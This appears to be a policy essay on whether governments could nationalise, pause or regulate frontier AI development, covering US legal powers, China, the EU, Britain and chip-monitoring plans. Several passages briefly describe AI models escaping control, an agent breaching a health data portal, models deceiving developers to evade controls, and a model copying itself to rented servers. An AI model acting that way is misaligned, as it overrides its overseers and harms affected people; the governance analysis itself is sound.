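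The American railways are a closer comparison. In December 1917, with wartime freight jamming eastern ports and rail yards, President Woodrow Wilson took control of most of the country's lines under a 1916 law. Officials ran competing companies as one system. The owners kept their shares and received payments based on their earlier profits. The government returned the lines in March 1920, although the railway unions wanted to keep them in public hands.

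A president could take over the AI laboratories on similar terms without having to buy a company for more than $1 trillion. But railway workers used equipment that already existed, whereas a laboratory depends on researchers who are inventing the next model and might resign. Wilson also took over the railways to move more freight, so a government that used his method to halt an industry would be doing something new.

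He also had authority from Congress. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without that authority, the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back. The September ruling on Anthropic suggests that some judges will defer to the Pentagon in wartime, but choosing a supplier is a much smaller step for the government than running a company.

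## How would China, the European Union and the United Kingdom respond?

China could take over its AI laboratories more easily than the United States could take over its own, but it has less need to, because officials already influence what the laboratories build and release. The European Union can restrict the sale of American companies' models, and the United Kingdom can test them before release, but neither can stop a company from training models in the United States.

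### Why Beijing can do without a takeover

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its safety and register it if it could influence public opinion, which covers most chatbots. Officials can therefore hold back a release by delaying registration. But the rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so delaying registration would not stop a laboratory from training a more capable model or using it internally.

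Officials have other ways to influence the laboratories. The Cairo Review describes a dense set of controls and calls the result "state steering". The last column of the table shows how officials could plausibly use each control after a capability shock.

| Control | How it works | Possible use after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Companies register public AI services with the authorities | Delay or refuse a release |
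| Data and cybersecurity rules | Officials review how companies handle data and protect their systems | Interrupt a company's work with a review |
| Compute | State-owned companies build data centres and lease them out | Slow a laboratory by withholding chips, or speed it up by supplying more |
| Party channels | Officials give companies guidance, often in private | Tell every leading laboratory to stop, without a public order |
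| State procurement | Government bodies and state-owned companies buy AI services | Reward laboratories that cooperate |

Seizing a laboratory might also damage it. Chinese laboratories depend on open research, commercial competition and engineers who could leave, so a company that answered to a ministry might fall behind even with more chips. Official plans to improve pay and let researchers move between companies and institutes suggest that the Chinese government knows this.

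It is less clear how closely the laboratories work with the armed forces. The Cairo Review sees no evidence of deep involvement, but a senior American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military. The official published no proof, and such cooperation would be easy to hide.

*AI 2027* had China begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The Cairo Review, writing that summer, thought China further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume. It expects Beijing to consider harsher measures under five conditions:

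- One laboratory or model becomes indispensable and resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident, such as a major cyberattack or widespread unrest.
- War or a severe crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
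- Beijing loses control of compute because its laboratories rely on foreign data centres or investors.

Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licences, compulsory government access and direct instructions. Only the second condition gives it an obvious reason to hold models back. Under the fourth, which the Cairo Review describes as perhaps the most important, officials would be more likely to use their new control to catch up. A breakthrough in California could therefore both tighten state control over Chinese laboratories and speed up their work.

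### Superintelligence or "AI Plus"?

China's published AI plans are mostly about using the technology. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for uptake of AI agents, smart devices and similar products: more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government.

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, supports the same conclusion. In its proposals for the plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but did not list AI models. The Cairo Review notes that the plan itself covers government purchases of compute services, model testing and the management of AI risks from development to use.

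Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should emphasise applications. But in April 2023 the Politburo had called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or merely general-purpose AI. American analysts who think China is racing tend to take the first meaning.

Specialists disagree about how much these documents reveal. The Cairo Review describes Chinese AI as industrial policy aimed at economic growth. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in 2025 that China was pursuing general intelligence by a wider range of methods than American companies, including robots that learn from the physical world. If they are right, counting only large language models would understate the Chinese effort.

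The companies are more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder has said that he wants to build artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the eventual goal. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Even allowing for increases since, that is far less than the $725 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. But Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips, so their lower spending does not prove that they are less ambitious.

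China's dependence on American chips is the strongest evidence against an imminent crash programme. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that American chips will still provide about 65% of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. American chips in data centres abroad would provide about 30% of China's total. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to rent this overseas capacity to Chinese companies.

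The documents and spending suggest that the Chinese state mainly wants AI throughout its economy, while some of its companies also want superintelligence. These aims are compatible, since a data centre that serves factories can also train models. Neither aim shows what Beijing would do after an American breakthrough. Stalin had only a small atomic laboratory before Hiroshima, but he ordered an all-out programme two weeks after the bombing. Xi would start with several strong laboratories but too few chips.

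### How Beijing reacted to the shocks of 2026

Mythos Preview seems to have worried officials in Beijing as well as Washington. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that shared alarm about the model led the two governments to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited China in May. The article relies heavily on American officials, who had an interest in presenting the concern as mutual. Still, the two governments resumed talks on AI that month for the first time since 2024, according to IANS.

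According to the Cairo Review, Beijing is likely to see the Fable 5 order less as a safety measure than as further proof that American laboratories are part of a national-security system. The order could also benefit China. If Washington can withdraw an American model overnight, foreign governments and companies have more reason to use open Chinese models that they can run themselves.

Chinese officials and commentators reacted to July's break-in at Hugging Face mainly by calling for governments to share information about such incidents. The state broadcaster's social-media account 玉渊谭天 argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the Chinese and American governments both need to know at once when a model escapes or goes out of control. In 2024, Chinese negotiators had treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical.

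The Chinese government was much less receptive when American executives asked for a slower pace in September. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*, reports that the foreign ministry answered with a single sentence promising to continue "open, inclusive development" of AI for everyone's benefit. State media attacked the executives' motives. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused the companies of trying to protect their market dominance while buying more computing power and preparing to sell shares.

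The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei calls for restraint while also demanding tighter chip controls. A Chinese official could reasonably distrust a slowdown designed by people who also want to keep China behind.

Senior Chinese scientists rejected a general slowdown too, but some would accept narrower limits. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace to depend on evidence and markets, but he also wanted a legal requirement for companies to report incidents.

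Gao's exception, a ban on systems that rewrite their own goals, may matter more than his slogan. Depending on how officials defined it, the ban could cover some forms of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei also wants to limit. China has no comprehensive AI law that could include such a ban, but its government said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

### From a summit in May to a summit in September

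American and Chinese officials began their formal AI talks in Switzerland in 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risk of losing control of AI, but the Chinese side soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". That November the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

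The second Trump administration showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China until Mythos. The next formal exchange after the May discussions took place during trade talks in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid and constructive. Putting the two countries' trade negotiators in charge gave the AI talks senior sponsors but also tied them to disputes over tariffs and chips.

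Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ slightly.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
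| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese statement did not use it. The administration uses the term for all AI, so the difference is probably in vocabulary rather than scope. Neither statement mentions limits on training or release.

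### What would count as an incident?

The United States and China still have to decide what the incident channel is for. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would want to convince Beijing quickly that it was not an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a narrower test based on serious harm, such as a shutdown at a hospital.

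The choice of test matters because a warning is most useful before harm occurs. Under Chan's test, officials might not report an agent that had entered a hospital's network but not yet damaged it. Triolo's test would cover this case but could produce many more reports, each of which might reveal something about a laboratory's secrets.

Each government would also need its own companies to report problems to it before it could warn the other. OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored security concerns for months before the July break-in, so a hotline between the two governments could easily have gone unused. Both countries are still working on reporting rules. The Super Intelligence Force may consider a legal duty to report, and Gong wants one in China.

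The Chinese side hoped to make progress in November on common definitions and grades of AI risk, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and widening the discussion to more countries. It also wanted consequences for a side that failed to report.

### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for a date and was referred to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and that Bessent had announced preparations on 10 November.

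Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI at the summit, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. He may have meant that each country should write its own rules.

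On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed never to let AI take major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Bessent added that competition would continue and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Like the 2024 nuclear agreement, the promise concerns how armed forces use AI, so it does not restrict which models laboratories can train.

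On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. It proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This may be the easiest subject for them to agree on, since Bessent had also hoped to compare methods of testing models before release. In early December the Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have met about them in Shenzhen.

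The leaders could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which HK01 expects Xi to attend. If they do not meet, a joint pause would look less likely, because it depends on trust between the two sides. Even a successful meeting would not make a pause likely. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What the European Commission can withdraw

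The European Commission has clearer legal authority over the release of frontier models than the White House. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has allowed the Commission to require a provider to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

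The European Commission would ordinarily take time to act. It can demand documents and test the model, and a panel of independent scientists can warn it of a serious risk. It may then hold talks with the company and accept binding promises instead of ordering it to withdraw the model. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but officials can skip this step when a threat to health or safety is too urgent to wait.

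In an emergency the Commission could therefore legally act within days, but its officials would need evidence that could survive a court challenge, and they would probably be reluctant to act against an American company during a trade dispute. If a US laboratory had discovered the danger and told only the US government, the Commission might not know there was anything to investigate.

The power also covers less than a full pause would. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could not stop a company from training a model in Texas or using it internally there. It also could not recall every downloaded copy of an open model. Its main leverage is control over access to about 450 million consumers, which gives companies a good reason to fix a fault but not to abandon a model they can sell elsewhere.

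### What Britain can learn by testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In late 2024, it examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It has no power to license models or block them.

Testing could still affect the response to a capability shock. If the institute found that a model could attack hospital software, it could tell the company, warn the hospitals and brief Washington, where officials have shown they can stop a release. British ministers would also have their own technical judgement, which most governments lack. But a company could ignore the findings or stop cooperating, and might be most tempted to do so when a rival was about to release a similar model.

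Companies may give British testers better access because the testers can't punish them. A licensing power would give Britain more control, but it could make companies more guarded or lead them to release their models elsewhere first. Ministers promised in 2024 to introduce binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. Requiring companies to report dangerous results would be a useful first step and would leave decisions about release for later.

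Unusually, British law could reach some of the people who build frontier models, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google could respond by moving the work, and much of its compute is already abroad. Britain could therefore delay part of one company's research, but this would do some harm to its own AI industry.

### Governments without a leading laboratory

A country that does not host a leading laboratory can pause AI at home by barring a model from public services, banning its sale or refusing to approve data centres. It can also accelerate adoption by training workers and buying AI services for schools and hospitals. Neither has much effect on how fast frontier AI advances.

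Buying a place at the frontier would be expensive. In 2025 the EU proposed to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The gigafactories would help European researchers and companies, but €20 billion is only about 3% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

Such a country also has little control over whether AI systems harm it or remain available to it. Users abroad lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision in Washington. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In November Australia agreed to start its own AI dialogue with China, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the country would set AI standards. A dialogue might bring earlier warnings, and an unsafe release could become less profitable if many countries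 had similar standards.

The Netherlands has much more influence over frontier AI than its own AI laboratories give it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China. The government could slow frontier AI in several countries by restricting exports more widely, though only gradually, because existing chips would keep working. It might not be free to decide alone. Amodei has asked Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would press America's allies to adopt the same controls on chipmaking equipment for China.

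## Could a government enforce a pause?

In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 within hours. Stopping an American company from training a model in an American data centre would be much harder, because no existing law clearly allows it. AI Futures Project claims that the government could require a slowdown today, but that claim is more convincing technically than legally. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of the powers a president already has, concludes that they could not support a full system for licensing the creation and release of frontier models.

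### What a president can stop under existing law

Export controls are the quickest power to use, as the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed. The letter relied on a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. But the controls would not stop a company from training a model in the United States with American staff and chips it already owns, because that involves no export. LawAI adds that the controls generally do not cover software published for anyone to use, so they would do little to restrict an open model.

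Lawyers disagree about whether the June letter went too far. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models themselves rather than the answers users receive, and that the department has said potential access alone does not count as a release.

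The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could plausibly use it to stop foreign investment in a laboratory or to cut off foreign customers. It is poorly suited to stopping domestic training. According to Lawfare, even using it to make American companies submit their models for review would probably stretch the law further than courts would accept. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's proposal also cites *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs. After that ruling, courts are unlikely to find that it authorises a halt to AI research.

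The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the government power over AI training inside the country. It authorises the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. LawAI suggests that officials could use this power to give scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or to order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and the act is meant to increase production. During Covid, the government used a related power to get masks and ventilators made sooner. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so a later order would depend on an extension.

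| Legal power | What a president could plausibly stop | Does it reach training inside the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Foreign access to a model, chip sales abroad | Only by excluding foreign staff |
| IEEPA | Foreign investment and foreign customers | Only where a foreigner has an interest |
| Defense Production Act, allocation | A laboratory's supply of chips, perhaps the training itself | Possibly, on an untested reading |
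| Defense Production Act, information | Nothing, but it can compel companies to report | It would reveal training but not stop it |

A president also has informal leverage, because the laboratories want government contracts, building permits and export licences. The Center for American Progress calls the June controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". A phone call from the White House might therefore secure a pause of a few weeks, but a company facing a year-long pause would have much more reason to sue.

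### Would a halt survive in court?

The most important precedent is the steel seizure case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided not to. In an opinion that courts still follow, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its will.

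Congress has passed no law on halting AI training, so a president who ordered a halt today would probably be in Jackson's uncertain middle category. If Congress considered such a power and rejected it, his legal position would be weaker. But even a president who eventually lost in court might keep a 60-day halt in place for nearly all of that time. In the steel case, although a trial judge ruled against Truman after three weeks, higher courts let the government keep the mills during the appeal, and the final decision came 55 days after the seizure.

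Mark and Scher (2025) examine the other likely challenges in *Governing AI R&D*. They expect courts to require a new act of Congress before an agency can license AI development, because judges are sceptical when officials claim sweeping powers under old laws. They also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They base this partly on a 1990s dispute over encryption software, in which the courts gave more weight to code that people read than to code that only a machine reads. That dispute left no binding precedent, so the question is still open.

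A ban on large training runs would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research. To keep research secret, the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Officials might be able to show this for instructions that let anyone build a weapon, but they would struggle to show it for a paper that makes training 10% cheaper. Many such papers together could still eventually make a limit on compute ineffective.

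Companies might also demand compensation on the grounds that a pause had taken their property, but a temporary halt probably would not count as a taking in most cases. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation. AI companies could also keep selling their existing models during a pause on training. Their best argument would be the money they had already committed, because courts consider such investments when they decide whether a regulation has gone so far that the government must pay. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has promised at least $518 billion for computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it.

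### Could the companies agree to stop?

If nobody can order a halt, the laboratories might arrange one themselves, but competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to limit output is one of the clearest violations. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and customers who prove they lost money can claim three times their losses.

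Companies that jointly paused training would still sell their existing models, so the pause would not quite be a limit on output. Their lawyers could present it as a safety standard. But it would delay better products, which rivals normally compete to offer. Each company may legally pause alone, as Anthropic did in November. The legal risk begins when companies promise one another that they will all stop, but without that promise, each has reason to fear that the others will continue.

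Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a way round this. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies in the interests of national defence, and a company that keeps to one has a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI lists agreements to pause or pace training runs among the possible uses. Unlike most of the act, this section does not expire. Trump could have offered the laboratories such an agreement in September 2026, when several of their leaders said they wanted to slow down. It would not have bound a company that refused to join, or protected those that joined from competition authorities abroad.

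### What Amodei wants Congress to authorise

In June 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a power to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026). His 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), goes further and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

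Several of these would apply before release. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The government could halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. Unlike a power over releases, the power to halt development could have applied to OpenAI's internal tests in July.

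Amodei does not want a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". The halt would apply to particular models that crossed a danger threshold. But if the leading laboratories are only a few months apart, all their models may soon cross the same threshold, and the halt could become a general pause in practice.

#### The waiting period

The speed limit would bar a new frontier model from helping to build more capable ones for 60 to 90 days. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that regulators could extend the wait and that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety research.

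The rule would have the most effect when AI was improving fastest. Suppose a laboratory finished a better model every 180 days. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping with research, the newest one could help half the time. If automation cut the gap between models to 30 days, any model allowed to help would be at least three generations old. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen could therefore accept the rule and expect to lose little.

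Inspectors would have to decide when a model had finished training, which is difficult because companies keep improving models after the main run. They would also have to distinguish ordinary programming from AI research, and safety work from capabilities work. A laboratory that wanted to cheat could describe a capabilities experiment as a safety test. Readers of AI Futures Project's similar proposal also objected that capabilities might build up during the wait without researchers learning how the newest model behaves in real work.

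#### Bills and critics

Of two proposals in Congress, one is stricter than Amodei's and the other is milder. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence outright. The FRONTIER Act, described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would provide for audits and require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. But the post argues that the government could act only after a large event, so officials might learn of an escape within three days and still have no power to stop the laboratory's next training run.

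Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar replied on the day the essay came out that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Others think he trusts the government too much. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that the essay explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who hold a kill switch. Le Pogam also expects large laboratories to write rules that only they can afford to follow.

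In June the government acted against one company without publishing its evidence, which gives some support to Le Pogam's worry about officials. Clear thresholds, published reasons and a quick appeal would reduce the danger, though each would give a laboratory more ways to delay an urgent halt. His point about large companies applies less well to the waiting period, which restrains the laboratories with the best models.

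A rule that applied only to American companies would also reduce their lead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait is a quarter to a half of that lead, although it would set the companies back by less than 90 days because researchers could keep using older models.

### How would inspectors enforce it?

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could stop dangerous training and how they might lose the ability to do so. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, bases his plan on chips, because nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of them. The plan works roughly as follows:

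1. The government bans training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.
2. Officials trace AI chips through sales and supply records and have their owners move all but the smallest clusters into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. Monitoring equipment checks whether the chips are training a model or only running existing ones. Training usually needs a great many chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a few can answer a customer's question, so the traffic between chips is a useful clue.
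4. Inspectors visit to compare the chips with the records and look for tampering. If they cannot trust the monitoring, the owner can switch the chips off in front of them.
5. Chipmakers account for everything they produce and supply only monitored data centres.
6. The government restricts research that would let people train equally capable models with far fewer chips.

Inside the United States, officials could start with the third step, since they already know which companies train frontier models and roughly where. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with the access of a senior employee, together with protected whistleblowers, could check how a company uses its compute. It also warns that a lab could evade the halt by selling computing time to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buying the data back. The project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data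 or training on their customers' data during the halt.

Auditors would need access that a company could not withdraw. Six researchers from METR have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, but only because Anthropic invited them. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter a bank without its consent.

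### What could rivals verify?

The plan becomes much harder when two rivals must convince each other that they are complying. Neither Washington nor Beijing now has inspectors in the other's data centres. Satellites can find large construction sites, but they cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' queries. The table applies Barnett's analysis to an agreement that would allow inspections.

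| What a rival would want to check | Prospects with inspections | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| That a known data centre is switched off | Good | The owner loses the income from it |
| That a working data centre is not training | Uncertain | Someone may find a way to deceive the monitors |
| How many new advanced chips exist | Fairly good | The few factories and their governments must cooperate |
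| Where older chips are | Partial | Smuggling and secret military sites |
| That nobody is doing banned research | Poor | A small team can work in private |
| That a country has deleted a dangerous model | Very poor | Copies are easy to make and hide |

Inspections of military sites may be the hardest to negotiate. A country with no large cluster on its bases could still refuse to let a rival inspect them. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips before it starts, which would make each side's promise less believable. Even for nuclear weapons, inspections took a long time to arrange. One commenter on AI Futures Project's post notes that the United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency only in 1988, after decades of arms talks and with Mikhail Gorbachev in power.

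An agreement between countries to pause would not need perfect verification. If a secret project could use only a few thousand chips, an honest country might accept the risk because the cheater would progress slowly. The agreement would become fragile once a few thousand chips were enough to train a dangerous model.

### How governments could lose the ability

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that need much less training compute, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of AI that operates autonomously. He considers six others difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody is tracking. The remaining four, which he considers reversible, are subverted monitoring, company lobbying, refusal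 to accept inspections, and weak enforcement.

The danger from better algorithms depends heavily on how fast they improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slow rate, 1,000 chips could do the same work in the same time after about four years. At the fast rate, it would take just over a year. A government that planned for the slow rate might find its limit on cluster size useless before its inspectors had completed an inventory of chips.

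A dangerous model is also much easier to run than to train. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones, and no country could prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains one.

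#### Is the window really closing?

The most serious objection is that rules based on training compute are already out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that progress comes mainly from ever larger pretraining runs, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. Developers can also improve a model after pretraining or let it reason for longer before it answers, and a rule that counted only pretraining would miss those gains. Barnett recognises the problem but points out that a model might need a large, monitored cluster to reason for long enough to become dangerous. That is plausible for now, but inspectors would have to measure all large uses of chips, which is more intrusive than measuring pretraining alone.

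His plan also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Anthropic's claim that AI did 26% of its research work under only high-level supervision suggests that the best models may be approaching that threshold. If a model has crossed it, limiting training is no longer enough, and monitoring would have to include the data centres that run models for customers.

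However, the window may close more slowly than the highest estimates imply. Joe Carlsmith cites an eight-month halving time, which is close to the slow end of Barnett's range, and a pause that prevented large experiments would probably slow algorithmic progress further.

Barnett admits that nobody may be able to tell when governments pass the point of no return, and concludes that they should prepare early. Since a deadline nobody can observe could justify preparations at any date, this argument is weaker for a permanent halt than for keeping records of chip sales, which costs little and would also help to catch smugglers. Barnett's institute favours an international halt, so his claim that preparation costs little warrants more caution than his account of how chips and models spread. A monitoring system that could halt every laboratory could also help a government to punish laboratories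 it disliked.

### Do governments have the staff, information and plans?

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* tests whether governments could act in time. It presents varied scenarios for four threats: loss of control, biological attack, cyberattack and the concentration of power. It also lists 65 things a government might need to do, such as containing a deployed model, and assesses whether each would help in a given scenario, whether officials could do it soon enough, and whether anything else could replace it.

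Raters have assessed only 13 of the 65 capabilities so far. In the large majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time without preparing for it. Existing agencies could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis but are much less ready for a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of those 12 could ruin the response.

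In the pilot, getting agencies organised ranked at or near the top under nearly every strategy for setting priorities that the researchers tried. But it was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. A crisis committee is worth having, but officials also need the power and the technical means to shut down a deployed model.

These numbers are very uncertain. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and call the results illustrative. Their scenarios also lean towards rapid AI progress, which makes governments look slower. But the general finding fits what happened in 2026, when the White House had to improvise its response to Fable 5.

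Governments also often lack information, and a halt order is of little use if officials don't know that a model has escaped. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident to the European authorities and has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian health portal. This happened because the law, which already requires reports of serious incidents, leaves room for doubt about what counts as one.

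Testing capacity is another weak point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposed rules and finds that they contain much less on measurements, thresholds and assessors than on overriding state laws. It concludes that "most of what would make the regime function has yet to be built". If a law let officials block a model only after it had failed a test, a shortage of testers would limit their power to block models.

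Legislation can move quickly in an emergency. A sceptical reader of AI Futures Project's post estimates that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, partly because it drew on proposals that officials had already written. A bill for a halt could likewise be written in advance and taken up once a capability shock made it popular.

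Recruiting inspectors and testing monitoring equipment against engineers who are trying to fool it would take longer. In the meantime, officials could rehearse a scenario from the crisis-preparedness paper in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers. They would have to work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to switch the servers off.
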